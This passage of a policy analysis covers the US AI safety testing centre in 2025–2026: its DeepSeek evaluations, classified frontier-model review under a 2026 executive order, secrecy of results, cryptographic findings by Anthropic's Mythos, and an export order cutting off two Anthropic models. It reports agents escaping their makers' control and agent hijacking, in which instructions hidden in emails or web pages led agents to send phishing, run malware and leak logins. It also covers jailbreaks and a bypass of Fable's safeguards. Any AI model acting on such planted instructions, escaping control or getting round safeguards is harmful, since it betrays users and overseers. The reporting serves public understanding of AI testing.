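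Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the view that the core mission would continue under a new name. The later record supports the view that the mission continued when it comes to what CAISI tests, but supports Carvao's view on whom the testing is meant to serve.

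The AI Action Plan of July 2025 added to both sides of the mandate. Trump's foreword to *America's AI Action Plan* (The White House, 2025) calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan asks CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and to help cyber incident response teams prepare for AI. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomes the section on national security evaluations as one of the plan's most promising. The plan also directs CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate" (quoted in Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*).

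### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's first big product under the plan was a study of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built privately with universities and other agencies.

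The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, acknowledged that DeepSeek was close to parity in science and mathematics. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

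The gap was much wider on security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for its user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, or wording a request to get past a model's refusals. With one common technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

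Any company that wants an agent to read its email needs the hijacking result, whichever country it is in. The cost comparison and the download count, which had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, have nothing to do with safety. They matter to a government that wants American AI to win foreign customers. Trump had ordered a programme to promote such exports in July, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). Lutnick presented the study in line with that aim, announcing that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped the study would win votes for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices.

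Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the study a political hit piece. Hartford builds uncensored open models, so he has a stake in the argument, but several of his objections deserve an answer:

- CAISI reported no backdoors or spyware. Users send data to China if they use DeepSeek's own service, but not if they run the downloaded model on their own machines. This is correct, though a model that is easy to hijack stays easy to hijack wherever it runs.
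- CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama or Mistral, which might have shown that weak safeguards are common to open models rather than peculiar to Chinese ones. CAISI did include one American open model, gpt-oss. But NIST's summary gives a single jailbreaking figure for the American models together, so a reader of the summary cannot tell how much of the gap comes from openness.
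- Nobody tested American models for American bias. Nothing in CAISI's mandate asks for such a test. The political measure also needs more care than one ratio allows: NIST later found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.
- Outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the center's next study of the company, bears on the last objection. V4 solved 74% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap may be wider on PortBench because it measures a different skill, or because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, more easily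 than to a private one.

CAISI combined the benchmarks using a method from exam scoring, which gives each AI model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, then calculates the chance of success from the difference between them. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was level with American models about two months old, but CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look bad.

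This time the cost comparison favored V4, which was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. The differences ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI published this result too, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that its staff wrote a hit piece, though the charge may still apply to the adjectives Lutnick chose.

CAISI's work on Chinese models also won it political support. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. In a letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it keep publishing where possible, and praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI might have had fewer Republican defenders if its mandate had still been limited to the 2023 task list.

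### New agreements and a missing web page

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that refusals do not interfere with testing. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

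CAISI also renegotiated the older agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in updated form (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The first agreements, in 2024, were about safety risks and ways to reduce them, while the 2026 announcement refers to national security and "the state of international AI competition". Improving the companies' products is still one of the aims, and this is the part of the arrangement most useful for safety.

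Later in May the Department of Commerce removed the section of its website that described the three new agreements, and gave no explanation, Transformer reported. The announcement is still available in NIST's email bulletin. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in July that frontier testing was continuing, so the agreements probably remained in effect.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, and within days replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still being onboarded, but Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. Anthropic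 had declined to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

Commerce could reasonably have objected to taking a director from a company that CAISI tests, but an official said only that the department had decided on a different direction. If Transformer's account is right, CAISI lost a director with first-hand knowledge of two of the leading developers because of a dispute about military use.

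Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department's April statement had called him "the next Director" without saying so. Morris noted in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that Commerce did not say publicly why he left. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then the body had been renamed again, to CAISSI.

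### Money and influence

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, according to Transformer. By that count, Britain's institute has almost six times as much money, and it has more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press leaves out the loan and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's.

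The difference may show in the results. Transformer looked at the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to the British institute and none to CAISI. This is not conclusive, because CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies cannot describe in public.

Funding does not fully explain the difference between the two institutes. Neither can compel a company to act, but the British one still appears to carry more weight with its government. CAISI seems to have tested one of two Anthropic models days before the US government cut off foreign access to both in 2026, but Transformer concluded that its findings had little effect on the decision. According to Morris, CAISI was also not among the agencies listed for "Gold Eagle", the White House's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

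### Bills to put CAISI into law

A future Commerce Secretary could rewrite CAISI's tasks as easily as Lutnick did, because no statute sets them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has proposed one. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, with $20 million a year. The centre would evaluate American and adversary models, make voluntary agreements with developers and share information with similar bodies abroad, except those in adversary countries. Its director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could advise the National Security Council directly, which might partly remedy the lack of influence.

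The bill gives the centre no power to regulate. It also bars every level of government from using what a developer shares with the centre to regulate that developer's related activities. This should make companies more willing to share, but if a test revealed a serious danger, a regulator could not act on the information. The director would decide whether to publish evaluations, and the law would expire after five years.

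The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that kept the bill under a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

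Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had also drafted a much larger package, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST but keep it within Commerce, and have it license the independent organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Most Democrats found that provision too broad, and by July it had left the package with almost no chance of passing in this Congress, so its sponsors began trying to pass parts of it separately.

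The smaller bill does not appear to have received a floor vote, but congressional interest in AI safety has continued. Senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill in September, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In November, Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that 26 House members, including seven Republicans, had founded an AI safety caucus. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

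### Whether Commerce is the right home

Some members of the House Science Committee have asked whether the Commerce Department, whose primary mission is to create the conditions for economic growth, should run safety tests on the country's most valuable products. According to Transformer, they have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, or to the State Department or the Pentagon. Obernolte's bill goes less far, allowing but not requiring the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move CAISI elsewhere within Commerce.

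The case for staying rests mostly on NIST's strengths. Fist told the committee that NIST is a viable home for this kind of testing because it has flexible hiring rules, relatively high pay and technical credibility, but acknowledged that security is not its core mission. Like Britain's institute, NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, which probably helps it get unreleased models from them. A move to the Pentagon would bring more money and weapons expertise, but it would make publication less likely, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that some developers would hesitate to cooperate.

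In the autumn of 2026 the White House informally asked CAISI's leaders to report to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Supporters think this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics fear officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

None of these moves would remove the conflict by itself. Lutnick wrote the promotion of American AI into CAISI's tasks, and CAISI would keep those tasks if it moved to a new department. Obernolte's bill would write part of that role into law by making "continued leadership in the United States" in AI research and development one of the centre's three basic activities, alongside measuring risks and sharing information about them.

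## American model testing moves from public reports to classified review

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws without human help. The company gave access only to a limited group of companies and organisations, which were to look for vulnerabilities. A public version with more guardrails followed in the second week of June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. For those two months, Anthropic decided which defenders had early access, and no federal rule governed its choice.

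President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement. The order does not name any model, but its testing rules concern the ability that Anthropic had described. Mythos was among the models that worried officials, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Gizmodo. A week after the signing, news broke that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test reports. Since then, the US government has told the public very little about what American frontier models can do.

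### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Under the frontier-model section of the White House order, the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the director of the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency) had 60 days to build a testing system. They had to consult the national cyber director, the President's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce (acting through the director of NIST). The order does not mention CAISI, which was already testing frontier models.

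Their first task was the classified benchmarking process that determines which models count as a "covered frontier model". It measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and the NSA director sets the threshold in consultation with other officials. The order has no equivalent test for anything else, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that evaded its operators' control, would not be covered on those grounds.

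The order directs the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, but it is unclear whether this means only the decision about which models are covered or also the decision about sharing. Budd (2026), the Republican senator who objected to the halt in CAISI's reports, read it as including sharing. Either way, the order does not provide for telling the public.

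The second task was to create a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, get it. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The developer can also choose those partners together with the government, whereas Anthropic picked its own for Mythos. Under the order, none of this can be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

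The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in this design. Developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, 30 days may be too short to find the danger, and the order came with no new funding. Federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models also become an attractive target for hackers.

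The same briefing describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June, three days after the order, which told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff. The NSA, which decides when a model's hacking skill is dangerous, is therefore among the agencies told to put such models to use. This may not distort the tests, but nobody outside government could tell if it did.

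### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and had probably never published most of them. The public ones included its studies of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking. On 9 June the Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause public reports while the government carried out the new order. CAISI could still test models internally and work with other agencies.

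The White House did not explain the decision. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that the President's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The newspaper's sources linked the pause to fears that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also described a dispute over responsibilities, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Both the security fears and the dispute could have contributed to the pause.

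If the pause was meant to last only until the order was in place, that reason no longer applies, because officials finished the testing framework in early August. Members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. In November, CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing reports, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

Budd had sent his objection to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and did not oppose its new role. He argued that open findings help other researchers and the people who build benchmarks, and that businesses need to know which Chinese models have security holes. He asked that CAISI publish "to the extent possible," which leaves room for withholding dangerous details.

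Mingyan Liu raised a more technical objection in October in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA director sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no qualified outsider can catch an error. Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards. These centres have secure facilities and cleared staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because companies currently have none to check themselves against.

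The proposal would probably catch technical mistakes with a tolerable delay. It would do less about conflicts of interest inside government, because several of these centres rely on the Pentagon for their work and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The agencies would still make the final decision, and the public would still not see the results.

### A framework that only the participants have seen

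On 4 August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss the voluntary framework. An official said it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The companies agreed to it, and the administration decided not to publish it.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people close to the talks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, and that neither of the last two conditions is clearly defined. Companies are to submit nearly finished models. A mixed group of officials reviews them, with no single agency in charge.

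The restriction to closed models does not appear in the executive order. It is odd because review before release matters more, if anything, for open-weight models. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after a bad test result, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Even without the restriction, a voluntary American scheme could not have reached Chinese developers, but it could have covered the American and European companies that release open weights.

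Those companies disagree about what the omission means for them. Some observers think it helps them catch up because they face fewer obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that they take to be "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights do not know whether they may submit a model, and Nolan's source said that only a handful of firms were present when officials discussed the framework. The complaint about exclusion from those discussions seems to me the stronger one, whatever the market effect, because a small developer cannot prepare for a rule that it has not read and that its largest competitors helped to settle.

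Under one reported provision, which goes further than the order, submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs during the review, and the developer's own employees have limited access. Developers often use new models internally for months before release, and an unreleased OpenAI model played a part in that summer's agent break-outs. Limiting internal use would reduce the risk of loss of control during the 30-day review, even though the order's benchmark does not measure that risk.

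Critics with very different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI and has co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act to that end. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, wrote that the process could influence how companies develop and use AI while its details stay confidential.

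Thierer's charge looks less exaggerated now than it did in August, when the order's ban on licensing seemed to count against it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". The article doesn't name the models, so it is hard to judge how widespread this is. But a company that depends on federal goodwill may treat a request as mandatory, especially since the government showed in June that it could cut off foreign access to a model.

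The framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The office of the national cyber director still declined to produce key documents afterward, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

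### The Accord and the intelligence director's task force

After a summer of reports about AI agents escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the companies for promises. On 29 September they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The last two letters of CAISSI's new name stand for the same term. Trump wanted "tremendous self-policing", but by November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their commitments.

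On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice, and describes it as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack top models in tests and to handle an encryption crisis. With its budget, CAISI could hardly compete with the NSA. CAISI's officials now answer informally to a White House office, and the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

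The Accord's first deadline is 31 December. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by then. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled. The gap is short and may do no harm, but each company could pick an auditor whose methods suit it.

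### The cryptography case

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, which describes two attacks its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other targets a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing excellent because the world is still moving to "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and can drop a weak candidate before everyone depends on it.

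The next findings did affect systems in use. According to VandeHei, Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA and CISA announced that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*.

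A day later The New York Times reported that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises that account. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but could not establish whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work, since the companies are responsible for their own security.

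The NSA has since denied that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked for a pause or a narrower programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*), so it has not denied the specific report.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some encryption that protects the internet. The new post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They announced no pause, justified the research as a way to give defenders time, and warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

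They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports coordination with national security agencies and accepts that researchers may need to delay disclosure while others prepare a fix. Goldwasser objects to slowing the research itself, because people trust an encryption method only after many experts have tried and failed to break it, and because mathematical discoveries do not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

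Whether a pause would help depends on how an adversary is likely to learn of the weakness. A pause leaves less to steal, but it delays only the Americans if Chinese researchers would find the weakness themselves. CAISI estimated in May that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the American frontier. If the gap is similar in cryptography, which nobody has shown, Chinese researchers could find the weakness independently in the first half of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the same period, and most organisations will be slower.

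That makes a long pause hard to justify, because defenders need to know how bad the weakness is before others find it. Goldwasser's argument is weaker against the other half of the reported request, because work by a small team under tight security can continue. This arrangement resembles how the companies say they have handled access to their findings. But a team reporting mainly to the NSA would give the agency early knowledge of weaknesses that it has reasons to exploit as well as repair.

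### Which results need secrecy

Secrecy is easiest to justify for a result that an attacker could use directly, such as an unrepaired software flaw, code that exploits it, or a method for weakening an encryption standard. Publishing a software flaw does little harm once the maker has repaired it and users have installed the update. A method for weakening an encryption standard may have to stay secret for much longer, because replacing the standard takes years and anyone who has stored intercepted messages can still decrypt them later.

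Deciding whether to name the affected standard is harder. Naming it would show attackers where to look, but it would also let banks and hospitals know what to replace first. Neither the government nor the companies named it in December. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the speculation that followed, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from exposure. The NSA reduced the problem somewhat by listing encryption methods for operators to remove, without disclosing the discovery.

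Developers might train models to pass a known test, which justifies keeping the questions secret but not the scores. In April, AISI published success rates for Mythos Preview, along with the limits of its own tests, without explaining how to carry out an attack. Attackers could learn from such a report which model is most useful to them, but they could already learn that from Anthropic's own announcement.

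The case for secrecy is weakest for studies of models that anyone can download. A foreign intelligence service can run its own hijacking tests on DeepSeek's models, but many American firms choosing a model can't. Officials might have an intelligence reason to withhold a report if they worry it would help Chinese developers fix weaknesses that American agencies would like to use. Withholding it would leave the models' users exposed to those weaknesses.

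Publishing the exact threshold for a covered model could tempt a developer to train a model to score just below it. There is no similar risk in publishing the rules about who reviews a model, what happens after a bad result, or how a company becomes a trusted partner.

Secrecy also does more harm when a result is harder to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) contrasts the two attacks that Anthropic published in July. Anyone can verify the attack on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtle gain in speed, and even a computer-checked proof helps only if experts confirm that the theorem matches the claim. Capability tests are more like the AES result, because outside specialists often need details of the set-up to tell whether a low score is due to the model or the testers.

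Without published results, auditors of frontier models also lack a common baseline. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers run crash tests, share the data with the public and set national standards. The auditors that the six companies hire by the end of December will have to judge cyber risk without knowing what score the NSA considers dangerous, unless they have the necessary clearances and the agency decides to tell them.

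## The 2026 American order that cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a compulsory power to bar Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed the voluntary testing order, which was written for Anthropic and other companies. The ban lasted 18 days. It covered allied governments, Anthropic's foreign engineers and, as worded, AISI, which had helped to test both models before their release.

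### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are in the same class of model, but Anthropic gives Mythos only to approved organisations. Fable has stronger safeguards, and Anthropic released it to the general public on 9 June.

Lutnick's letter arrived three days later, on a Friday at 5.21 p.m. Washington time. It applied to foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad, and Fortune (2026) reported that it also covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's older models stayed available.

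Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes a second letter that Lutnick sent on 26 June. It restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's own foreign staff and for approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". For four days, Mythos 5 was back in use while Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, remained blocked. This was probably because officials knew exactly who was using Mythos and trusted a list of names more than Fable's guardrails.

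Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Anthropic's notice, which Willison (2026) reproduces. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but foreign users of Mythos had to wait longer. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

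### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually runs export controls through a public list that sorts sensitive items into categories, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence. BIS can also bypass the list by sending one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for particular transactions.

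Commerce sends such letters fairly often. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, explains that they typically go to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment and concern specific customers, many of them in China. They often precede a broader public rule. The Anthropic letter was broader than usual, since it named no suspect customer and covered every foreign national. Its text became public when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

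Lutnick cited two powers. The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second comes from a regulation that allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

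*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, is the fullest legal account. The firm accepts that the second finding has some factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do in a cyberattack. But it knows of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for everyone abroad, as the letter did for British hospitals and Chinese intelligence agencies alike.

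Officials had few better tools, partly by their own choice. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued a public rule that put model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, on the control list. Trump's Commerce Department dropped the rule that May because it "would have stifled American innovation". Just Security points out that without broader rules, the department may have only one-off private directives left. Mayer Brown suggests a middle course, in which BIS would identify the technical abilities that worry it and publish them in a temporary category of the control list, so that every developer would know in advance what needs a licence. But the NSA's threshold for a covered model is classified, so a useful public category might have to disclose something the government has decided to hide.

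### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The regulations cover both items sent out of the country and "deemed exports", which happen entirely within the United States. A company makes a deemed export when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, for example by letting an engineer from abroad read controlled designs in California. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country.

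Neither fits a chatbot well. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of these models never leave American servers, and that only access to a capability crosses the border. A user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the design or the source code.

Most existing law weighs against Commerce's position. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a "release" must reveal the technology itself. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access is not a release and that even a brief look at an item need not be one. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the machine-readable form in which companies sell most software, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that in three advisory opinions,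 from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. All three were still on its website in June. The Remote Access Security Act, now before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

Commerce has two possible replies. One relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Someone with enough access to a model can transfer much of its ability this way, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing so. The comparison with object code weakens this reply, because BIS does not treat the possibility of laborious copying as a release.

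The other reply, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that an answer containing information needed to develop a controlled item is itself controlled technology, and the user has clearly received it. This seems to be the better theory, but it would support a much narrower order. Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models, not for dangerous answers, and it did not name any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

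Commerce probably had its strongest case for applying the order to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving them the weights does reveal the technology. Yet Anthropic's foreign staff were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

A court may never settle the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may make the case moot. The government could then use the same reading of the law again without a court having ruled on it. Mayer Brown warns that a broad version of that reading could affect any American company that sells AI services to foreigners over the internet or employs foreigners to maintain them.

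### The reasons and the objections

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Reddie, the information came from an Amazon researcher and reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Officials had a serious reason to care about a bypass, because only safeguards keep Fable's public users from hacking abilities like those of Mythos. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously, Axios reported.

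Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In the demonstration the company had seen, the bypass led only to minor, already known software flaws, and it found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could detect them without a bypass. Before the launch, the American government, AISI and private testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities, though testers had found narrower weaknesses.

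Anthropic also argued that no developer can build perfect safeguards. It aims to make bypasses narrow or expensive, and then to catch people who use them. To help catch them, it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which some customers dislike. The company wrote that recalling models over a single narrow bypass would stop new releases across the industry. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a statute to set out a "transparent, fair, clear" process.

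Reddie agrees that nobody can yet build a model that is impossible to misuse. This does not settle the case in Anthropic's favour, because an imperfect safeguard matters more when the model behind it is more dangerous. The case depends on how much more the bypass let an attacker do than other models already allowed. Anthropic made a specific claim about this, which outside experts could test if they saw the demonstration. The government's letter contained nothing specific to counter that claim.

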